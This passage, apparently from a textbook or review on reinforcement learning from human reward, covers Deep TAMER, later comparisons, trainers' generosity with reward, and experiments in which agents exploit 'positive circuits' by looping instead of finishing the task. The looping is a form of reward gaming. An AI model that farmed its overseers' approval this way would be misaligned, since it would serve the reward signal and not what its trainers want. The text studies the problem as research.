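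Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER agents reach a good policy after very few attempts, but that well-tuned autonomous learners reach higher final performance after many more. The evidence that TAMER's final performance is lower comes mainly from Tetris, since Sarsa-20 only matched TAMER in mountain car. They suggested relying on human reward early in training and on environment reward for fine-tuning, and later built agents that combined the two.

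### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum works only if someone has already chosen useful features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn the Atari game *Bowling* from the screen image. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The agent's state was the two most recent images, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. It chose among four actions about 20 times a second.

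Warnell and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network in two parts. The first part compressed the images into 100 numbers. Before any person was involved, they trained it on screens from random play by having another network reconstruct the original images from those numbers. They then froze the first part, so only the smaller second part, which predicted human reward for each of the four actions, had to learn from the trainer.

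Deep TAMER also let the agent reuse feedback. The original TAMER learned from each press only once. Deep TAMER stored every press with the actions it might refer to, and learned from random samples of these every ten steps. Each new press also triggered its own update, so the latest feedback took effect immediately. Trainers typically sent a signal every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the model made about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback.

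The way the agent measured its errors changed too. Deep TAMER compares a press with the prediction for each action separately, using the loss

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where w is the action's share of the credit. In the mountain-car example, the original method computed a single error of 0.825 from the weighted average. Deep TAMER would compute errors of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the three credited actions, and push each prediction towards +1 in proportion to its credit. The original method makes no correction if one prediction is too high and another too low but their weighted average is right. Deep TAMER corrects both. Warnell and colleagues thought this better reflected the idea that a trainer judges individual actions, but they didn't test the change on its own.

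Finally, they made the delay window much longer, so that it covers delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 steps a second, that is 76 steps, each with about 1.3% of the credit. In a small comparison, this worked better than a distribution that favoured delays of under a second. Trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

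Knox and Stone had justified the short horizon by arguing that trainers foresee an action's consequences, but these trainers often waited to see them. Myopic learning still worked because the result of a throw arrived within four seconds, so a wide enough window could connect the trainer's feedback to the throw. That window would be too short for a game of checkers lost through a mistake made half an hour earlier.

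Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each played two games of *Bowling*, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images. Those agents didn't learn a useful policy, probably because a weighted sum of pixel values carries little information about where the ball should go.

The average Deep TAMER agent overtook the trainers' own average score after seven minutes and passed a professional game tester's score by the end of the session. Six of the nine agents scored higher than the person who had trained them. They also beat the best earlier method for *Bowling*, which had learned from human demonstrations. Deep reinforcement learning programs of the time scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, some after days of training. Warnell and colleagues thought this was probably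 because the game gives points so rarely.

Two games give only a rough measure of a trainer's ability, and trainers who had played more might have been harder to beat. Still, the result supports Knox and Stone's argument that it is easier to judge how well a task is done than to do it.

### The cost of judging every step

*Bowling* suits this kind of training because the trainer can see within seconds whether a throw was good. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had 50 people train a version of Deep TAMER that could choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any point on a map. They trained it to bowl, to find treasure in a maze it could only partly see, and to catch an opponent in a similar maze. Bowling agents trained by the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests averaged 10 points more than standard reinforcement learning agents given the same time. Their treasure-hunting agents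 also learned faster. In the chase, the two approaches did about equally well, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that Deep TAMER had trouble with more complex tasks.

Trainers with quicker reflexes got better results in the chase. Zhang and colleagues suggested that these trainers' feedback lined up better with the relevant actions. The algorithm uses the same delay window for every trainer, so it can assign most of the credit from a slow trainer's feedback to the wrong part of the chase.

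Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, then compared this version with GUIDE, in which trainers hover a mouse to give a continuous rating. They also recruited 50 people, who each gave feedback for 10 minutes. The two methods did about equally well at bowling, but GUIDE's success rate in the maze tasks was up to 40 percentage points higher. GUIDE also added the trainer's ratings to an environment reward and counted rewards much further into the future (γ = 0.99), so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from Deep TAMER's short horizon.

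Work on a physical robot has a similar limitation. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) compared TAMER with SEED, a method that builds behaviour from ready-made skills, on three tasks, each requiring a long series of actions. Given the same amount of human feedback, SEED learned all three tasks and TAMER completed none. The ready-made skills probably account for some of the gap, because they leave the trainer with fewer decisions to judge.

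TAMER takes a lot of the trainer's attention even when it works. Deep TAMER's trainers typically sent around 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, or more than one a second. The reward model reduces the work by extending each judgement to similar situations, but where it generalizes badly, the trainer has to notice the mistake and correct it. Knox and Stone recognized in 2009 that they might have to modify TAMER for tasks where the trainer can't see everything the agent does or the results come much later.

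TAMER also ties what the agent learns to the particular behaviour the trainer approved. Suppose a trainer has taught a myopic Kermitbot the way to the water, and someone then moves the water to another part of the maze. The reward model still rates moves toward the old spot highest, because it has learned which moves the trainer liked, not that the trainer wanted the robot to reach water. The trainer would have to punish the old route and teach the new one turn by turn. Knox and Stone later gave TAMER's reward model a longer horizon to see whether trainers could teach the goal instead.

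## Why agents that maximize human reward can circle instead of finishing

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that an agent with a longer horizon may learn never to finish the task, because it can collect more reward by continuing. The risk grows when the trainer gives reward more freely.

### Trainers are generous, even to failing agents

Knox and Stone added up the feedback from two earlier experiments, in which 27 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 trained them in mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, a tendency Knox and Stone call reward positivity. The other, a mountain-car trainer, gave equal amounts.

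Good performance by the agents doesn't explain why trainers give more reward than punishment. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game, and many of those agents averaged less than one line. All eight still rewarded more than they punished, much as Sophie's trainers had done early in their sessions.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, found a similar surplus of positive feedback in a small pilot study with a physical robot. They had 14 people give positive or negative feedback by pressing keys while the robot replayed recorded attempts to pick up a soft toy and put it in a new place. Although half of the attempts were clear failures, the ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cuter one with larger eyes. The difference between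 the faces could be chance (p = 0.06), but people favoured reward with both. Some also encouraged the robot aloud or remarked that it was trying its best.

The surplus of reward over punishment can depend on the agent's earlier behavior. In a dog-training experiment from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), average feedback was slightly positive when the virtual dog had behaved badly beforehand and negative when it had behaved acceptably.

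### When circling pays better than finishing

Suppose a trainer gives Kermitbot +1 for each step towards the water and nothing for a step back. The robot can go forward and back between two cells forever, earning +1 every two steps. A loop that brings more reward than punishment each time round is called a positive circuit.

To compare circling with finishing, imagine a simpler maze where the water is one step from the start. Stepping into the water earns 10 and ends the episode. The robot can instead follow a loop through the start that pays 0.5 on every step. The return from circling is

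G = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

Reaching the water returns 10 at any discount factor, because no reward follows it. Circling returns 0.5/(1 − γ), which exceeds 10 when γ is above 0.95. At γ = 0.99, circling returns 50, so the trainer would have to press the reward key more than 50 times on arrival to make reaching the water the better choice. At γ = 1, the return from circling is infinite, so no number of presses is enough.

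In this example, the robot loses by finishing because the end of the episode cuts off all further reward. Now suppose that reaching the water sends it back to the start and that later rewards continue to count. Even if the robot then circles forever, the return from going to the water first is

10 + γ × 0.5/(1 − γ)

Circling from the beginning has a return of 0.5 + γ × 0.5/(1 − γ), which equals 0.5/(1 − γ). The two returns differ only in their first terms, so going to the water has the higher return by 9.5 at every discount factor below 1.

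| Discount factor | Circling forever | Water, if the episode ends there | Water, if the robot restarts and then circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10 | 59.5 |

The same reasoning applies to any trainer who is generous with reward. If a trainer adds a positive constant c to the reward for every step of a continuing task, the return of every policy rises by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy doesn't change. In an episodic task, a policy that takes n steps to finish gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so slower policies gain more and a policy that never finishes gains the most.

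Programmed bonuses can also make agents circle. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that a reward for progress adds up to zero around every loop only if it equals the change in a score assigned to each state, as in the bonuses of Ng and colleagues. The rewards a trainer gives by pressing keys are unlikely to take that form.

Positive circuits may also explain why earlier systems that learned from human reward discounted future reward more heavily than systems with programmed rewards, whose designers rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone found this pattern when they collected γ values from the human-reward systems, in some cases by emailing the developers.

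| System | Type of task | γ | Weight of a reward ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Episodic | 0 | 0% |
| Cobot | Continuing | 0.7 | 3% |
| Sophie's Kitchen | Episodic | 0.75 | 6% |
| Robot trained with reward and guidance (2011) | Continuing | 0.75 | 6% |
| Robot trained by voice (2010) | Episodic | 0.9 | 35% |
| Robot trained by imitation and live feedback (2011) | Continuing | 0.9 | 35% |
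| Prosthetic arm | Continuing | 0.99 | 90% |

The arm seems like an exception only because its steps are so short. At Sophie's discount factor, the loop in the example would be worth just 2. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and some designers may have kept whatever value worked.

### Nineteen trainers' rewards in mountain car

Knox and Stone first tested the idea without new trainers, using the reward models that 19 people had produced while training TAMER agents in mountain car. They kept each model fixed and used its predictions as the reward for a version of Sarsa(λ) that could search up to three steps ahead. They ran it with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes each, and stopped an episode if the car hadn't reached the hilltop after 400 steps.

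At γ = 1, the car used all 400 steps in each of the last 500 episodes under all 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, it did so under 18 of them. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were repeating a circuit. The agents often drove well at first, for varying lengths of time, before their performance collapsed.

All 19 models also predicted more human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With the trainer's judgements held fixed, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the agents better at maximizing human reward but worse at the task.

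An important weakness of the experiment was that the trainers had originally worked with myopic agents and had probably adapted their feedback to those agents. Someone watching a car rock back and forth without leaving the valley might well start to punish it.

### Training Kermitbot with a longer horizon

To allow for such reactions, Knox and Stone had people train Kermitbot live at different discount factors. They built an agent called VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, a standard planning method. The agent knows the layout of the maze, so it can tell which cell, s′, each move leads to. Every 20 milliseconds, it goes through all 30 cells and updates the value of each one:

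V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The maximum is over the four possible moves, and Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted human reward for a move. Suppose the model predicts 1 for the move into the water and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. The cell beside the water gets a value of 1, the cell before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to the start. The robot takes the move with the highest value in the bracket.

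About 40 of these sweeps fit into a single move, so VI-TAMER behaves almost optimally for its current reward model and takes at most a few moves to adjust after the trainer changes that model. If the robot fails to reach the water, the cause is therefore probably an unsuitable learning objective rather than a planner too weak to pursue it.

The trainers first steered Kermitbot to the water three times, practised training it, and then trained a new robot until it had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone promised a 25% bonus to the half of the trainers whose robots performed best. They randomly assigned each trainer a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After excluding faulty records and people who had given almost no feedback, they had 42 trainers left.

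Success fell steadily as γ rose. All ten robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times. Knox and Stone's significance tests imply that seven of eight did so at γ = 0.7, five of ten at γ = 0.9, and one of seven at γ = 1.

At each discount factor γ where some robots never reached the water, those robots had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any robot that did. The highest ratio at which a trainer could still succeed also fell as γ rose. This is what we would expect if generous trainers were making it worthwhile to stay in the maze, and it would be hard to explain if human reward only measured how well the robot was doing.

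Knox and Stone then searched each trainer's final reward model for positive circuits, which is possible in a maze with 30 cells. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83%), including all ten from the γ = 0 group. The robots in that group still reached the water because a myopic agent ignores the future reward it could get by circling.

Trainers changed their behaviour in response to the robot. Everyone in the γ = 0 group gave more reward than punishment, as did five of the eight trainers at γ = 0.7. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. One person in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

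Knox and Stone suggest that generous trainers were more likely to fail at high discount factors, and that the robot's behaviour also led people to punish more. The first effect can explain a difference only among the successful trainers. But the trend towards punishment also appears when the trainers who failed are included, and trainers were assigned discount factors at random, so at least some of them must have been reacting to their robots.

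Even among trainers who gave more punishment than reward, about half left a positive circuit somewhere in the model. A trainer can punish more than they reward overall and still approve of enough moves in one part of the maze that the agent gains reward by circling there. The seven models without a positive circuit all came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of reward per unit of punishment.

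### Why punishing every move is no general cure

If every reward is negative, the robot can't gain reward by going in a loop, and it can limit the negative reward it accumulates only by reaching the water as soon as possible. This works in the maze because the episode ends only when the robot reaches the water.

Many tasks can also end in failure. If a driving agent loses 1 unit of reward for every second on the road, it loses 600 by completing a ten-minute journey but only 10 by crashing after ten seconds. A designer who makes all feedback negative therefore assumes that every ending is a success. Knox and Stone rejected this approach because they wanted trainers to decide which endings were good.

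Both problems also occur in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that keep collecting positive reward without attempting the demonstrated task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that negative rewards lead agents to end the episode as soon as they can. In both cases, the algorithm implicitly assigns a value of 0 to everything after the episode ends, so the agent does better by continuing when rewards are positive and by stopping when they are negative.

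Removing positive feedback would also limit what trainers can express. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 survey, says that removing it might prevent positive circuits, but that people use reward and punishment in different ways. An agent might find complex tasks harder to learn without positive feedback, although the survey says this needs more research.

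Eggers and colleagues tried a milder correction, a version of TAMER that checks a person's feedback against an environment reward. If the person keeps approving of poor actions, it randomly turns some of the positive feedback into punishment. In a small game with a treasure to find and holes to avoid, this version did better than ordinary TAMER when two-thirds of the feedback was positive, but its score was still below zero after ten episodes. The method also needs a programmed reward to identify poor actions, so it can't be used in tasks that rely on a human trainer because nobody can write such a reward.

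Another possibility is to give the agent a positive reward for every step after it finishes. Knox and Stone thought this might be closer to how animals experience the end of an activity, since finishing usually frees them to do something else rewarding. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly warns that people comparing pieces of an agent's behaviour may not think of the time after a task as worth nothing. But a designer would still have to choose the amount, since too little would leave some circuits more attractive than the goal and too much could make a crash attractive as well.

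This choice doesn't arise in a continuing task, where the agent starts again after each ending. The value of an ending is then the reward the agent expects after restarting, which rises as the trainer gives more reward.

### Sending the robot back to the start

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this one change. The trainers had the same task, and 107 of them remained after exclusions.

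This time a long horizon did no harm. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times, the highest success rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9. The differences among the groups with γ below 1 were small enough to be due to chance. Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 group as the first successful case of non-myopic learning from live human reward.

Only 12 of 23 robots succeeded with a discount factor of γ = 1. Without discounting, any policy that keeps earning positive reward in a continuing task has an infinite return, so the agent can't use returns to tell a good policy from a poor one.

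Giving more reward relative to punishment also no longer hurt performance. At discount factors of 0.9 and below, the more successful robots had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment, as one would normally expect. At 0.99 and 1, the ratio had no clear relationship to success.

Myopic robots reached the water about as often as long-horizon ones, so these results alone give no reason to prefer a long horizon. But a long horizon might let a trainer teach the goal as well as the route. Knox and Stone therefore tested the successful robots, without further training, in two situations where repeating the route was not enough.

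In one test, each robot started from ten different cells off the shortest path, some of which it might never have visited. Robots with higher discount factors were more likely to reach the water within 100 moves. In the γ = 0.99 group, 18 of 19 reached it from all ten cells. The discount factor may not explain the whole difference, because the groups may also have explored different parts of the maze during training.

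In the other test, Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the shortest path, two cells below the water, and set the predicted reward for moving into the obstacle to 0. The robots had to find a way around it.

| Discount factor | Successful robots tested | Reached the water despite the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

No robot with a lower discount factor managed it. The long horizon helped, but more than half of the γ = 0.99 robots still failed, probably because many trainers had rewarded the moves of a particular route instead of giving most of their approval at the water. Several trainers described roughly this strategy. Even with a long horizon, an agent can plan towards a goal only if the trainer's rewards make that goal stand out.

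### Where the repair broke down

VI-TAMER can update every cell 40 times between moves only because the maze is tiny. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate its updates on the states it is likely to reach soon. Many common algorithms do this, including Q-learning and Sarsa(λ). Knox and Stone call such updates locally biased.

Another version, aVI-TAMER, plans by simulating runs of 40 moves from the robot's current cell. The water is only 19 moves from the start, but with four choices at every move, there are so many possible runs that the planner spends most of its updates on nearby cells. In a new experiment, 41 people trained one of the two versions on the continuing maze at γ = 0.99. The median robot first reached the water after 70 moves with VI-TAMER and after 250 with aVI-TAMER.

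Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward was again responsible. Every cell starts with a value of 0. If the trainer approves of a few early moves, the values of the cells around the robot rise, while distant cells stay at 0 because the planner hasn't updated them. The robot then tends to stay where it has earned reward. It can't learn that the moves near the water are good until it makes them and the trainer responds.

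Maps of the learned values supported this explanation. Knox and Stone gave both planners records of the same four training sessions, and aVI-TAMER often left the values of cells far from the robot's path at exactly 0. It also made fewer updates per move, with a median of 589 in the continuing task compared with VI-TAMER's 4,800. Knox and Stone doubted that this difference mattered much, because four times as many updates would extend aVI-TAMER's exhaustive search by less than one move.

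A designer could set the initial reward predictions high for unfamiliar moves so that the robot tries them. But the robot would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had discouraged, and might seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone thought a milder version might work, with the initial predictions set near the trainer's average reward, but they did not test it.

With aVI-TAMER, robots were not clearly more successful overall in a continuing maze than in an episodic one, but their good behaviour may have been more stable. Of the robots that completed an early trip by the shortest route, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing maze, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one. With so few robots, this difference could be due to chance.

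Results were better with the 19 mountain-car models. When Knox and Stone made that task continuing by restarting it after each trip, the car reached the hilltop faster at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, saving an average of 153 steps per trip at γ = 0.99. But long horizons still hurt performance, which declined once γ went above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

### A weaker planner that did better

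In the last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit or reaching the water ended the episode. In the continuing version, both sent Kermitbot back to the start. Trainers now had to teach it to avoid the pit and reach the water, and constant punishment would probably have taught it to jump into the pit.

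After exclusions, 59 people each trained either VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER in either the episodic or the continuing maze, all at γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER in the continuing maze did best, and was far more successful than VI-TAMER in the episodic maze. Its advantage over aVI-TAMER in the continuing maze was less certain. Knox and Stone had expected the pit to increase the continuing version's advantage, but for aVI-TAMER there was still no clear difference between the two versions.

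In the episodic maze, more robots using the weaker planner, aVI-TAMER, than robots using VI-TAMER reached the water ten times (p = 0.04), although they weren't clearly faster to reach it the first time. Knox and Stone's explanation is that aVI-TAMER was less likely to find the positive circuits in its trainer's rewards, so it did better by failing to achieve an undesirable objective. VI-TAMER could find these circuits easily, and at a discount factor of 0.99 they were often worth more than the water.

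This makes it risky to judge a learning objective by how well a weak agent behaves. The agent may be doing well only because it hasn't yet found the behaviour its objective favours most. The mountain-car agents similarly drove well until they learned to maximize their predicted reward.

### What designers should do

Knox and Stone recommend that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. For practical systems, they prefer myopic learning because most real tasks are too large for an agent to plan as thoroughly as VI-TAMER does. They see longer horizons as a subject for further research.

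The advice is based on two small tasks, the maze and mountain car. The first live experiment had as few as seven trainers at some discount factors, and its training sessions lasted only a few minutes. All the trainers used the same kind of two-key interface. Knox and Stone warn that a different interface, set of instructions, algorithm or task might change the results qualitatively. For example, if the punishment key had been worth −3 instead of −1, many circuits with a positive total reward would have had a negative one, even if the trainers had pressed the same keys.

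Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to live key presses. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated preferences between short pieces of behaviour in 90 small mazes and learned a scoring function from those preferences. They compared an agent that treated the scores as reward and maximized their total with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. In deterministic mazes without discounting, the first agent never finishes if the best available loop has a positive total score, and always heads for an ending if that total is negative. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better.

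## Dog-training experiments on what people mean by reward and punishment

Knox and Stone found positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn the learner net reward on each pass, in most of their trainers' reward models and treated them as a problem for designers. Psychologists and computer scientists Mark Ho, Michael Littman, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil used these circuits to find out what people mean by a reward. Trainers who expect the learner to collect as much reward as it can should avoid creating such loops, but those who use reward to tell the learner "that was right" have no reason to worry about them.

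### Incentive or message

Parents who give a child a sticker for using the toilet might expect her to conclude that the toilet is a good way to get stickers. Or they might expect her to reason that they don't hand out stickers for nothing, so using the toilet must be right. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, turned these two expectations into two model learners. If F(s, a) is the trainer's feedback on action a in state s, they choose as follows:

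- The reward-maximizing learner takes the action with the highest F(s, a) plus the discounted feedback it can collect afterwards.
- The action-feedback learner takes the action with the highest F(s, a), because it treats feedback as a sign of whether the action was correct.

The two learners behave identically when the discount factor is 0, as it is in TAMER, so a TAMER agent acts like the second learner. They also behave identically in a task with a single choice, such as which of several levers to press. An experiment can distinguish them only if the task has several steps and the discount factor is above 0.

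### A loop through the garden

Ho and colleagues built such a task on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The trainer has to teach the dog to follow the path to the house (up, up, right, right) without stepping in the garden.

Suppose a trainer praises every correct move (+0.5) and scolds every wrong one (−0.5). The dog can then walk in a circle:

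| Move | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 |
| Right, along the path | +0.5 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 |
| Down, through the garden | −0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden and back to the start | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

An action-feedback learner would learn the way to the house from this feedback, but a reward-maximizing learner with a long enough horizon would keep circling. To teach the second learner, the trainer could give reward only for entering the house, or punish the wrong moves enough that each loop yields a negative total reward.

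In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each trained a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog was new to the trainer and made one move, and together the dogs covered every possible move on the grid. After each move, the trainer set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The answers showed how each trainer would reward or punish every possible move.

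Feedback on the loop's six moves had a positive total for 36 of the 39 trainers, and the average total was +1.20. Most trainers also seemed to know that a dog would like feedback with a positive total. When Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, 35 said yes.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reported the same data in more detail in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Feedback averaged −0.03 over all 24 moves, so people rewarded and punished about equally. The loops that gave a net reward therefore didn't come from a general tendency to reward more than punish.

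The slider might have mixed two kinds of feedback, since a shock or a treat matters to a dog in itself, while scolding and praise are closer to messages. Ho and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with 80 people. Half used a scale of physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a scale of verbal feedback, from harsh scolding to strong praise. The feedback contained a positive circuit for 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group, so trainers apparently used the two kinds of feedback in much the same way.

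### Trainers who rewarded the path in both directions

The average combines two quite different ways of training. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 trainers by the similarity of their feedback, they found two clusters of 17 people each and a mixed group of five. The 2019 analysis, which used a different measure of similarity, produced groups of 15, 16 and eight. Only one person, in the mixed group, gave feedback that suited a reward-maximizing learner.

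The first cluster rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the action-feedback model predicts. The second rewarded any move onto a permitted tile, so a dog walking along the path away from the house still got praise. Ho and colleagues call this state training. It creates even easier circuits, because a dog can earn praise at every step by moving back and forth between two path tiles.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of this. Before starting, participants described what they had to teach, and only five of the 17 state trainers didn't mention the house. The state trainers may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. Or they may have assumed that a dog sees two kinds of ground, path and garden, and needs to learn which is allowed.

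State training is difficult for both models. If a trainer praises a step forward and a step back equally, an action-feedback learner has no way to choose between them. It would learn to avoid the garden but might never reach the house.

### Teaching one dog over several days

A trainer who intends reward as an incentive might still praise every small success at first and withdraw the praise later. The second experiment allowed for this by having 37 people train a single dog over eight "days". The dog's moves were the same whatever the trainer did, but the trainers believed they were having an effect. The dog wandered at random for two days, improved, walked the path perfectly on days six and seven, and went round the loop on day eight. The trainers expected a bonus if the dog did well alone.

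On the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, with an average of +0.67. Rewards for correct steps had shrunk as the dog improved but remained well above zero.

The 2019 paper extended this to 41 new trainers and a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. By then the loop's average total was only +0.19, which could be due to chance. Trainers still gave each correct step on the path about 0.43 on average, slightly less than praise. Ho and colleagues point out that other loops may still have had positive totals, and that a trainer who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative.

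Still, this is weaker evidence for their view than the first experiment, since fading rewards eventually have the effect a designer of incentives would want. But people also cut the reward for entering the house, which counts against that interpretation because someone trying to make the house more attractive than the path would have had no reason to do so.

### When the dog exploits its trainer

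None of these dogs learned from the feedback, so the trainers never saw the harm a circuit can do. Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learners responded to feedback. Trainers had ten days, each ending when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps.

Four of the six types of learner maximized reward. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned with a correct map of the garden. In each pair, one expected nothing from untried moves and the other was optimistic about them.

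The remaining two learners tried to infer the trainer's target policy, π*. They began with a list of policies the trainer might have in mind and updated the probability of each one as feedback arrived:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Each factor is the probability of one piece of feedback, f, if π* were the target. Ho and colleagues' version treats praise (+0.5) as 2.7 times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one, and a biscuit (+1) as 7.4 times as likely. Doing nothing is equally likely either way, so it leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged.

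In all three experiments, people taught every type of learner to stay on the path, or nearly so. But only the learners that inferred a policy reliably went on into the house, while the others collected praise on the path and turned back. The results changed little when the learner sometimes moved at random, or when it was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet instead of a dog.

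All six types of learner could learn the task within the time limit. Ho and colleagues showed this by simulating a trainer who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. With human trainers, the reward-maximizing learners that planned did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because planning made them better at finding the circuits. Knox and Stone had seen the same pattern in the maze with a pit, where their weaker planner did better.

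When the dog was exploiting the rewards for the three steps before the house, it would have helped to reduce those rewards faster, but people reduced them no faster than when the dog was learning properly. In one experiment, dogs that planned even got slightly more reward for those steps than dogs that learned by trial and error.

Kermitbot's trainers, by contrast, had shifted towards punishment when the robot had a long horizon. The two results are compatible, because Ho and colleagues tested for adaptation in the rewards for correct steps, and a trainer can also discourage a circuit by punishing the steps back. Any extra punishment the dogs received was not enough to get them into the house.

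Another explanation is that people did intend their rewards as incentives but designed them badly. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive circuits by mistake. Ten short days may also be too few for trainers to work out why a dog keeps turning round at the door. The experiments can't entirely separate what trainers meant from what they failed to notice, but adding up this feedback produces the wrong behaviour in either case.

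### Why a learner might treat a person's reward differently

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that learners should treat reward from a person differently from reward from the world. Honey is rewarding in itself, while walking to the shop that sells it is valuable only because it leads to honey. A learner on its own has to discover the walk's value from experience, but a teacher often knows it already and can teach it by approving of the walk.

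Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares to get the praise, she should eventually stop when he isn't there to give it. If she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she has no reason to stop when he leaves, and she can keep sharing long enough to discover that it brings her friends. She might even come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Ho and colleagues treat this as a further step, in which the learner adopts what the teacher finds rewarding.

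A learner who treats feedback as information about an action's value can also draw conclusions about actions nobody has commented on. When a mother scolds a toddler for climbing on a chair beside the kitchen counter, he can infer that climbing on the counter and playing with the shiny knife there are bad ideas too. If he treated the scolding merely as a penalty for climbing on the chair, he would need some other way to connect it with the knife.

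Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, children who had received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards stopped. Biologists have also found surprisingly few animals that teach by reward and punishment, which would make sense if such teaching works well only for learners that can guess what the teacher has in mind. But most of the evidence for the necessary mental abilities comes from studies of imitation and demonstration, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested those abilities with reward and punishment.

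The argument also applies to Cobot's satisfied users, who stopped rewarding actions they still liked. According to Ho and colleagues, a lack of feedback is not a signal, so a learner should not change its estimate when it gets none. With some trainers, however, a lack of feedback is informative.

### Learning what a trainer's silence means

Dog trainers often use many treats and very little punishment. A dog that expects a treat for the right move can conclude that a move was wrong when no treat comes. If the trainer only punishes, getting no response would mean the move was right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built two algorithms that take these training habits into account.

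The first, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), treats feedback as one of three messages: reward, punishment or silence. It assumes the trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and misjudges it with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems correct, and with probability μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. This gives the following probabilities.

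| Feedback | If the action was correct | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

In Loftin and colleagues' experiments, a cartoon dog stands in a cornfield and has to run towards rats that appear at the edges. Suppose the dog doesn't know which way to run for a rat in a particular place, so up, down, left and right each have a 25% chance of being correct. It runs left, and the trainer does nothing. With ε = 0.05, what the dog should conclude about running left depends on how the trainer usually uses reward and punishment.

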